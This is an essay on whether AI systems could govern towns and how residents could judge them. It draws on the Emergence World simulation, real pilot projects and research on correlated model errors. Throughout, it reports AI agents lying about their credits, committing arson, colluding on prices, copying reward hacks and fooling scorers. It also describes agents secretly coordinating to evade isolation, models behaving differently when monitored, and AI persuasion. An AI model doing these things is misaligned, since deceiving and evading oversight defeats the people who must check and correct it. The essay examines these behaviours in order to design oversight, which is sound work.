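The crime totals in the table come from Emergence AI's own summary, *Emergence World*, and the deception figures come from Akkil and colleagues. The crimes counted are punches, thefts and arson. Each daily figure is the total divided by the number of days the town lasted.

| Model running the town | Crimes | Crimes per day | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed deceptions |
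|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.3 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 46 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| All four models | 352 | 23 | 3 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 46 | 10 | 5 |

If the people of a sixth town had to choose one of these governments by crime totals alone, they would rank GPT-5-mini second, or first if they judged by deception instead. Yet everyone in its town was dead within a week. Its agents committed few crimes because they did little of anything. They cast no votes and didn't do what they needed to do to stay alive.

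The crime totals are also misleading about the two most violent towns. Gemini's town had nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but it also lasted nearly four times as long, so the crime rates were about the same. Breaches of the rules made up 5.3 per cent of actions in Gemini's town and 4.6 per cent in Grok's. If the towns were judged by survival alone, Gemini's would tie with Claude's for first place, because no agents died in either.

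Akkil and colleagues report 11 indicators and say that no single one is enough. Several make the mixed town look good even though seven of its ten agents died. It came first for the share of buildings its agents visited, the share of tools they used and the amount they traded. The inequality measure leaves out the two towns where nobody survived and covers only surviving agents in the others, so it can improve when the worst-off die.

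Most people who heard about the study probably heard about it from the news. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, reported crime, survival and voting, and its headline called Claude the safest. The headline fairly summarized those three measures, but neither the article nor the company's summary gave figures for deception, the measure on which the winning town did worst.

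### What the orderly town's record left out

The agents in Claude's town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI reads this as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, in which agents keep voting but rarely disagree. The agents had instructions to weigh each proposal and not simply vote for everything. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable.

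The voting rules could be a more innocent explanation for the high approval rate. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had backed it. The agents cast 332 votes, or 5.7 per proposal, so voting probably often ended before the remaining agents, some of whom may have disagreed, had voted. Akkil and colleagues also point out that so many votes suggest real engagement. Good proposals and uncritical voters would both produce a high approval rate, so the rate can't show whether the agents judged proposals critically. A better test would be to submit some plainly bad proposals and see whether the agents rejected them.

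The evidence of deception is stronger. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's records showed that it still had credits. The agent's instructions included its balance at the start of every turn, so an honest mistake is unlikely.

Akkil and colleagues found such cases by having another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read all 70,489 actions in the five towns and flag possible lies. They then checked each flag against records of payments, votes and other events. All 29 flags in Claude's town identified real falsehoods, but the researchers set aside 11 that came from experiments in which agents spread a false claim to see how others would react. They confirmed only 12 of the 28 flags in the mixed town. Gemini had sometimes flagged an agent for truthfully reporting a theft or a fire.

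The figure of 18 shows that a town can have no crime and still have residents who cheat each other, but it doesn't establish that Claude's agents were the least honest. A single lie told to five agents counts as five, and the 29 flags came from about six episodes. All of Claude's agents also survived the whole run, which gave them more time to lie than the agents in the towns that collapsed. In Gemini's town, the researchers could not check another eight suspicious claims.

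Two details matter for judging an AI ruler by its track record. The lies came to light because the simulation kept a record of credits that agents could not alter. The AI judge flagged nothing in Claude's town during the first nine days, so an inspector who left after a week would have reported no deception there. Akkil and colleagues argue that the differences between the towns were visible within the first week, which is true of crime but not of deception in Claude's town.

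### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town shows how well a model's record in one place predicts its behavior in another. The table gives the percentage of each model's actions that broke the rules.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Claude did not keep its clean record in the mixed town. In its own town, a Claude agent called Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Those were the only three breaches by Claude agents in 8,168 actions, so Claude remained the most law-abiding model by a wide margin, while Gemini remained the least law-abiding.

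Grok's rate changed far more, falling to about a tenth of its earlier level. Anyone who had judged Grok by its own town would have expected it to behave much worse. Akkil and colleagues think the better-behaved agents around it restrained it, an example of behaviour spreading between agents.

That may be right, but the agents' roles could also explain some of the change. Grok filled all ten roles in its own town and only three in the mixed one. Roles or luck seem to have mattered a good deal, because two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded breaches and the third committed three. Rerunning the town with the roles swapped between models would help separate these explanations.

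### How far to trust the comparison

The towns had no human citizens, which is the most serious limitation for judging AI rulers. The same ten agents made the laws and lived under them, so the study shows how groups of agents run their own affairs, not how an AI system treats people who depend on it. The agents also controlled removal, a power that residents of a real town would want for themselves. Emergence AI describes an agent called Mira that cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

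The published figures come from one representative run of each town. Emergence AI ran each version several times and found the same broad pattern, but it did not publish how much the numbers varied. The gap between no crimes and 683 is probably too large to be due to chance, but others, such as the gap between Grok's and Gemini's rates of rule-breaking, could easily be, especially with only ten agents per town.

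Some of the published numbers also conflict. The company's summary gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in Akkil and colleagues' paper adds up to 237 breaches. Flora set 56 fires according to one passage of the paper and 28 according to a table. Akkil and colleagues do not explain either difference, but they say they are releasing the logs, which would let outsiders recount.

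The instructions also encouraged some of the trouble. They listed punching among the ways to gain influence before adding that physical violence was criminal. They told the agent acting as conflict mediator to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontation as one of its methods. Every town had these instructions, so the comparison between models is still fair. But the totals are weak evidence of how much crime the same models would commit under sensible instructions.

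Emergence AI chose smaller, cheaper models because the runs were long, and their developers' best models might have behaved differently. The company has announced a second season on the *Emergence World* project page, with larger models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, but it does not seem to have published any results from it. As of early December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the study or run a similar one. Two earlier simulations, Stanford's Smallville and Altera's Project Sid, were much shorter and each used models from a single company, so they don't compare rival models.

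### Real trials

In the real world, AI systems assist governments but don't run them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish being governed with AI, which is already common, from being governed by it, which they don't expect soon. Judges have consulted chatbots about the meaning of words in laws, and in 2023 legislators in Brazil passed the first law written entirely by AI. In these cases a person still makes the decision and can be held responsible for it. The people behind four projects have gone further, or have promised to.

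In 2024 a librarian, Victor Miller, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make all the decisions. According to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, he won 327 of the 11,036 votes in the August primary, or 3 per cent. He came fourth of six, and only the top two advanced to the November election. Miller then announced a group to promote AI decision-making in government.

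If Miller had won, voters could have removed him and VIC at the next election. But OpenAI had more immediate power over VIC because the chatbot ran on its models. During the campaign, the company cut off access to VIC for breaking its rules on political campaigning, and Miller had to relaunch it. If a mayor relied on such a system, the supplier could shut it off overnight, and residents would have no say.

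**Sensay Island, Philippines.** In 2025 Dan Thomson, founder of the British startup Sensay, declared a small island in Palawan province a country governed by AI. Tech.eu's *Can algorithms rule better than humans?* reports that its cabinet consists of 17 chatbots modelled on historical figures, with Marcus Aurelius as president and Winston Churchill as prime minister. People who register as "e-residents" are supposed to submit proposals, which the chatbots debate and vote on, and humans then carry out the decisions.

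McBride reported for CNN in 2026 (*He declared a new country governed by AI*) that the island's cabinet had only one inhabitant to govern, a groundskeeper named Mike. Thomson said about 12,000 people had registered interest in becoming residents, and the residency programme is due to start in 2027. No country recognises the island, and Thomson had not responded to CNN's request to confirm his lease documents.

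Thomson says residents will be able to nominate a replacement for any cabinet member and a vote will follow, but he doesn't make clear who votes. If the chatbots decide, as they do on other proposals, they will vote on their own replacements. Alondra Nelson, a fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told CNN that the project was deeply undemocratic because a single company and founder control it. Her criticism seems right, since the company creates the chatbots and could presumably change or switch off any of them.

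**Albania.** The Albanian government calls its AI system Diella a minister and has given it a role in public procurement, the buying of goods and services with public money. Procurement is a common source of corruption, so results from Albania would be useful. In a video message in November 2026, Diella presented a new model for centralising purchases, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*. The same month, Prime Minister Edi Rama told a forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for procurement run entirely by AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje*. Because this is still an aim, people evidently make at least some of the decisions.

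Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, alleges that Diella was a cover for a scheme to embezzle public money. Whether or not the allegation is true, officials who control the information an AI system receives, or what happens after it decides, could use its reputation for neutrality to hide their own conduct, whatever the system's own motives. Rama's government introduced Diella and can presumably withdraw it, but it is unclear whether Albanians have any way to remove it other than voting out the government.

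**Abu Dhabi.** The largest project is in the United Arab Emirates. *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026) describes a plan for an "AI-native" government that would anticipate residents' needs and handle routine tasks automatically. Residents already use part of it, an app called TAMM, to renew identity cards, book doctors and pay parking fines. According to *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026), the app sometimes acts before they ask.

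The work involves more than 40 government bodies, and 95 per cent of the government's staff have had AI training, according to *TAMM & AI in Government* (Yovchev, 2026). *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that a partnership with OpenAI is supposed to cut processing times from days to minutes, and that officials plan to make AI agents part of the workforce. In late November 2026 the UAE announced 17 more partners for its wider effort to put AI agents into government services, according to *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (The National, 2026).

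All of this concerns administration. Abu Dhabi's human rulers still set policy and could order the system switched off, although that will become harder as more services depend on it. Residents don't elect those rulers, so they can't vote the system out.

### Whether any two trials are comparable

No two of these projects are similar enough for a useful comparison. VIC never took office, and Sensay's cabinet has no population whose health or income anyone could measure. Diella deals with one task in a national government, while Abu Dhabi's system handles many routine services in a rich emirate. If Albania paid less for its roads next year and Abu Dhabi issued permits faster, nobody could tell from those results which AI system was better.

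Abu Dhabi began offering to sell its system abroad in October 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026). If several cities ran the same software, their residents could compare waiting times. Any difference would probably be due more to each city's officials and budget than to the software they shared.

For now, the more useful benchmark is a government that does the same job with people. If Albania does hand procurement to AI, its citizens could compare the price it pays for a common medicine or a kilometre of road, and the number of firms that bid for each contract, with those in neighbouring countries. They would need figures from suppliers or outside auditors as well as from the ministry. Even then, a good result would show only that AI and officials together did well, unless the government also published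 which decisions the system had made and which of them people had changed.

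## Whether AI rulers would be independent yardsticks for one another

Suppose five similar towns hand their main decisions to AI systems, and residents can compare accurate figures for taxes and services. Five human mayors would have at least roughly independent types, but five copies of one AI system have the same type. If one copy skims, the others probably do too, so residents who compare tax bills would see no difference.

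### The chance that every ruler is bad

The following calculation does not come from any of the economists' models, but it extends the two-town case with one more number. Let p be the chance that a ruler is good, n the number of towns, and s the chance that all the towns run the same model. If they don't, assume that their types are independent. Then

chance that all are bad = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁿ

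This chance matters because, when the towns' costs match, a bad ruler goes undetected only if all the others are bad too. The table gives the result when p is 0.7.

| Number of towns | s = 0 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

If the rulers are independent, five towns are enough to make it nearly certain that at least one ruler is honest. If there is an even chance that they all run the same model, the risk that none is honest falls only to about half of what it is with a single ruler, and adding more towns barely lowers it further. As the number of towns n grows, this risk approaches s(1 − p), where s is the risk with a single ruler and 1 − p is the chance that all the rulers run the same model.

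Matching results also become less reassuring. Suppose all five towns charge the same, which means the rulers are either all good or all bad. If their types are independent, the chance that they are all good is 0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), or about 0.99. If s is 0.5, the chance is about 0.74, barely higher than the 0.7 that residents started with.

Residents could presumably find out whether their towns run the same model. It is harder to tell whether models with different names are alike, and s has to include this hidden similarity. Under the formula, residents get exactly 1 − s of the benefit that independent rulers would bring, so anyone who measured that fraction could calculate s.

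### How alike AI models are

Nobody has measured whether AI rulers would tend to be honest or dishonest together, but researchers have measured whether AI systems make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the first set and 60 per cent on the second. If they had chosen wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13 and 33 per cent of the time.

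Kim and colleagues found that using models from different developers, the usual remedy proposed for shared errors, made surprisingly little difference. After they allowed for accuracy and other known characteristics, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, although the researchers knew of no public statement connecting them. Two towns governed by those models would in effect have had the same ruler, though their residents would have thought the rulers were different.

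More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even though they compared each model only with those of other developers. This suggests that AI rulers would share even more of their mistakes, since a system able to govern a town would have to be more capable than any of those models.

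Software engineers have measured the value of variety more directly. They sometimes commission several versions of a program and let the versions vote, so that one version's fault does no harm unless others share it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with programs that twelve AI models had written for 224 problems. Groups of five programs achieved 0.44 of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, and groups from a single model achieved less than 0.3. It is a large assumption that honesty follows the same pattern as programming faults, but if it did, s would be 0.56 and the chance that all five rulers are bad would be about 0.17.

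In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) are more positive about variety. They ran 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Even so, voting among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed.

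Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. AI rulers would face the same problem if a national law gave them all one vague goal. If they were told to keep costs down, rulers from five developers might all neglect the roads, and comparing their towns would not reveal it. Giving the towns different instructions would reduce this risk but make the towns harder to compare.

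Towns could also choose models that have been shown to differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models, including some from 2026. They measured how differently two models put text together by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their answers jointly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different. Choosing the most different pairs instead of the most similar would roughly halve shared failure.

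All these figures depend on what researchers count as independence and on which models and questions they include. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that these choices can drastically change estimates of how alike models are, so no single value of s deserves much trust. If a question has one very tempting wrong answer, two unrelated models may both pick it, just as two honest mayors may both underestimate a flood. The reason for a shared failure hardly matters to residents, though, because they can't detect it by comparing rulers either way.

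Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that using one algorithm everywhere is less of a problem than critics have supposed. They discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where the main fear is that one algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. They may be right about those decisions, but residents who want to judge their AI rulers have another reason to want variety. Comparing copies of the same system cannot expose the faults they share.

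Mistakes on exam questions are also a poor guide to motives, and the limited evidence on conduct is mixed. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. But crime totals in Emergence World's simulated towns ranged from none to 683, even though the towns had the same rules and instructions. Models may therefore differ more in how they behave than in what they get wrong, in which case using models from different developers would be a better safeguard than the exam results suggest.

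### Deciding which town gets which model

If towns chose their own AI rulers, many would probably choose the most popular one, and rich towns might buy better models than poor ones. Residents could not then tell whether one town did better than another because of its ruler or because of its wealth. A central authority could avoid this by assigning models at random.

The chance that all the rulers are bad would depend on how the authority drew lots. If five towns each drew separately from the same five independent models, some towns would usually draw the same one, and on average only 3.4 models would be in use. The chance that all five rulers are bad would then be about 2.5 per cent. If the authority instead assigned each model at random to a different town, the chance would be 0.2 per cent.

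Kim and colleagues tested randomly assigning AI models to firms in a simulated job market. Twenty firms were filling the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If every firm had used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20 per cent. If the firms' choices had been independent, it would have been 0.3 per cent. Random assignment removed most of the overlap. It may have removed more than these figures show, because some applicants were presumably wrong for the job and any good model would have rejected them.

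The authority could also move models between towns every few years. If tax bills rise wherever one model goes and fall after it leaves, the model is the likely cause. But rotation gives a model that is about to move a reason to leave road repairs to its successor.

### Rulers that don't compete

Rulers with different types could still produce matching tax bills if they avoided competing with one another. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that AI agents setting prices in simulated markets with few sellers soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to. The agents seem to have done this partly to avoid starting a price war. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several goods divided the market among themselves. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026),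 Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that much simpler learning programs can also arrive at high prices.

AI rulers would be in a similar position, since each could see its neighbours' tax bills. If all five take a rent of 150 per household, no town looks worse than another and no ruler risks removal. Collusion might even be easier for rulers than for firms. A firm can win customers by undercutting its rivals, but a ruler gains little by cutting its tax, because its position is already safe.

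Residents could change this by rewarding the best ruler, but if the reward is another town to govern, each success puts more towns under one model, until there is little left to compare. Shleifer's scheme for regulated firms would avoid that if each town paid its ruler's developer according to average costs in the other towns. The developer would then profit from spending less than the others, without taking over their towns. Someone would have to check that the savings did not come from worse services, and the scheme would fail if the developers colluded or could not control what their systems did.

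Careful instructions might help too. Fish and colleagues found that small, apparently harmless changes in the wording of an agent's instructions greatly affected how far prices rose. But this means a town could also encourage collusion with a phrase that nobody thought important.

### Cheating that spreads

Even rulers that start out different may come to behave alike by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that could see only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34 per cent of the agents that saw one still went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating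 neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Residents need published scores to compare AI-run towns, but those scores could also make the rulers behave more alike, as the shared record did with Vaid's agents. Suppose one ruler shortens its hospital waiting list by removing patients from it, as some English hospitals did, and comes top of the table. The other rulers can see that the trick worked and might copy it, even if their types were independent at the start.

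It is hard to say how far this would go. On another problem, none of the 3,055 agents in Vaid's networks cheated, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task. It also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so a developer's good result in one setting may not hold in another.

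Stopping AI rulers from communicating is an obvious precaution, but it could fail. OpenAI tried to isolate its agents from one another during a hacking test in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them got in touch anyway and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Many had accidentally impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

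Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary of the same title that two models took part, one accounting for only about 5 per cent of the activity. Both were OpenAI models, so the incident is not evidence that rival developers' systems would cooperate. He also reports that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. This is only partly reassuring, because a published ranking of towns would be a kind of automatic scorer, and every ruler ranked would have an interest in learning how it worked.

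Isolation has other limits. The agents that divided up markets could not communicate directly, so cutting contact would not have stopped them. Neighbouring towns also have to work together on floods, roads and epidemics. And contact can spread warnings as well as tricks. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody had warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted: 82 per cent of agents then cheated despite a warning. It would probably be better to let AI rulers communicate through a channel that people can read, and to treat any other contact as grounds for removal.

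Rivals might also report each other, and a developer would have a commercial reason to train its system to do so. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* followed 100 agents working on mathematics problems. Fourteen per cent cheated, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reported that about 24 per cent acted as whistleblowers. The whistleblowers checked for fake proofs, warned other agents and filed complaints, but could not stop the cheating because they had no way to enforce the rules.

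Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* mentions no evidence that any agent in the Hugging Face case tried to report or stop the others. It suggests this is because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Residents could not count on reports from rival AI rulers, and would need someone with the power to act on any they received.

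### Rulers that please the judge

The bad ruler that economists describe seeks money or power. An AI ruler might instead seek high scores, because of how developers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a grader, usually automatic, scores a model's behaviour, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model can learn to do what people want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward.

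Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about their grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. More training had made the model more sensitive to what the grader supposedly rewarded. A released model would have had safety training, so it might be less extreme.

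As long as the grader rewards what people want, a model that pleases graders behaves just like one that serves people. This form of pooling is in some ways mild, because a ruler that pleases graders would keep taxes low and waiting times short for as long as residents compared them. But it would have no reason to look after anything outside the ranking, such as the supports of a bridge. Højmark and colleagues also cite signs of the same tendency in models from several developers. Five rulers from different developers might therefore all have excellent records and neglect the same things.

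Bevan and Hood's remedy for gaming was to keep hospital managers unsure of what the government would measure and when. This would work less well on an AI ruler that can tell when someone is checking. Some models in Højmark and colleagues' study recognised that they were being tested and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, says that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

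AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people catch an AI system misbehaving are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), says that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. People can compare tax bills without monitoring anyone's reasoning, but to find out whether matching bills are due to honesty or collusion, they would need to know what the rulers were telling each other.

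The best way to judge a ruler that behaves well only when inspected is to collect results that it does not control and cannot quickly fix. Residents could send water samples to a laboratory elsewhere, and patients could report how long they had waited. A ruler that noticed an inspection could not make up for three years of bad water in an afternoon. Such independent data would expose false figures and brief shows of good behaviour, but not neglect of something that nobody had thought to measure, or a rent that every ruler took equally.

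Residents might well use AI to analyse the data, too. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family of models rated a small Qwen model correct on 71 per cent of questions and a more accurate model from the Llama family correct on 67 per cent. An AI analyst could favour one town's ruler in the same way without anyone planning it. But analysing the data without AI might not be practical. METR's investigators had so many long records to read that they left much of the work to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

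### Talking residents out of the comparison

Even residents who have accurate figures may accept an AI ruler's bad excuse for poor results. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed British policy in writing with either an AI system or a human. The AI systems moved people's agreement with a position by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points, and ordinary people by about 5. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to give real money to charity.

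An AI ruler could discuss the tax bill with each household separately, whereas a mayor who blames fuel prices gives the whole town the same speech. The AI could also answer every objection with more facts about fuel, wages and snow than anyone could check. The experiments measured opinions right after a conversation about national policy. People may be harder to persuade about a bill they have to pay, although a ruler would have years to persuade them.

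AI's advantage in these experiments came from the amount of information it could supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than coached debaters. A town could impose the same limit on its AI ruler when the ruler writes about its own record. The ruler would then be only as persuasive as a very good debater, though it could still talk to every household at once.

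Critics of the ruler could also use AI, and their persuasion might offset the ruler's if their system were about as capable. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that success in persuasion could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI. In an AI-run town, that would probably be the government.

### Keeping one town under human rule

If AI rulers may all share a type, residents could use a town with human rulers as their benchmark. Suppose that people run one of the five towns, that they are good with probability 0.7 regardless of what the AI systems are like, and that there is an even chance that the other four towns run the same model. The chance that all five rulers are bad is then

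0.3 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.05

This compares with 0.15 for five AI rulers. If the four AI-run towns certainly share a model, the human-run town lowers the chance from 0.30 to 0.09. Adding more towns run by that same model would not lower it.

The human-run town would have to stay independent, which may be difficult. Its officials would probably use AI for advice, as officials elsewhere already do, and if they used the same models as the other four towns, they could make the same mistakes. Residents might also leave for better-run towns. The remaining taxpayers would then cover the fixed costs, and the town's government would look worse than it was.

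If AI did govern better, the arrangement might also be unfair to people in the human-run town, who would be paying higher taxes for worse services so that everyone else had something to compare with. The other towns could compensate them. In return, those towns would get both a benchmark and access to people who still knew how to run a town, whom they would need if they ever wanted to remove an AI ruler.

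A bigger problem is that a human benchmark is too easy to beat if AI rulers are much better than human ones. Suppose an honest human government needs 2,000 per household, while an AI system could provide the same services for 1,000. An AI ruler could charge 1,400, keep 400 for other purposes and still look cheap compared with the human government.

### When nobody knows the best possible result

Comparing AI rulers with each other would not reveal the missing 400 either. In the table, the true cost in each AI-run town is 1,000, but no resident knows that.

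| AI-run town | Tax | Gap that residents can see | Rent that they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 0 | 400 |
| B | 1,410 | 10 | 410 |
| C | 1,420 | 20 | 420 |
| D | 1,450 | 50 | 450 |

The ranking is correct. Town D has the worst ruler, and its residents lose 50 more than those of town A. But every ruler takes at least 400, and that amount cancels out when the towns are compared. Replacing D's ruler with A's would recover only 50 of the 450 that D's residents lose.

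Comparing towns also fails to reveal skimming when human mayors all skim equally, but people then have other clues. Builders know what a road costs, retired officials know how many staff an office needs, and old budgets show what earlier governments managed. If AI rulers worked in ways that no person could match, none of these people would know what was possible. The rent also might not be money. A ruler could put less effort into the town than it was capable of, or use part of the town's computers for something else, and residents would not notice because the government would still be better than any they had known.

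A newcomer could reveal some of what the others withhold. If another developer ran town D for 1,100 without cutting services, the other three rulers would have to explain why they charge more. A new developer has more reason to undercut than one that already governs a town, so it would make sense to put one town out to tender every few years. This works only if the new system is as capable as the old ones and does not share their type. A newcomer that charged 1,390 would win the tender but leave nearly all of the rent in place.

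For a few tasks, mathematics can set a limit on performance that does not depend on any ruler. Given a map and a list of streets, one can often prove that no route for the rubbish lorries could be more than, say, 2 per cent shorter than the one in use. A town could require its ruler to supply such proofs and have a simple, separate program check them. Residents would then know the most the ruler could be wasting on that task, even if every other ruler wasted the same amount. But this works only for precisely defined problems, and nobody can write a formula for the lowest possible cost of a good school.
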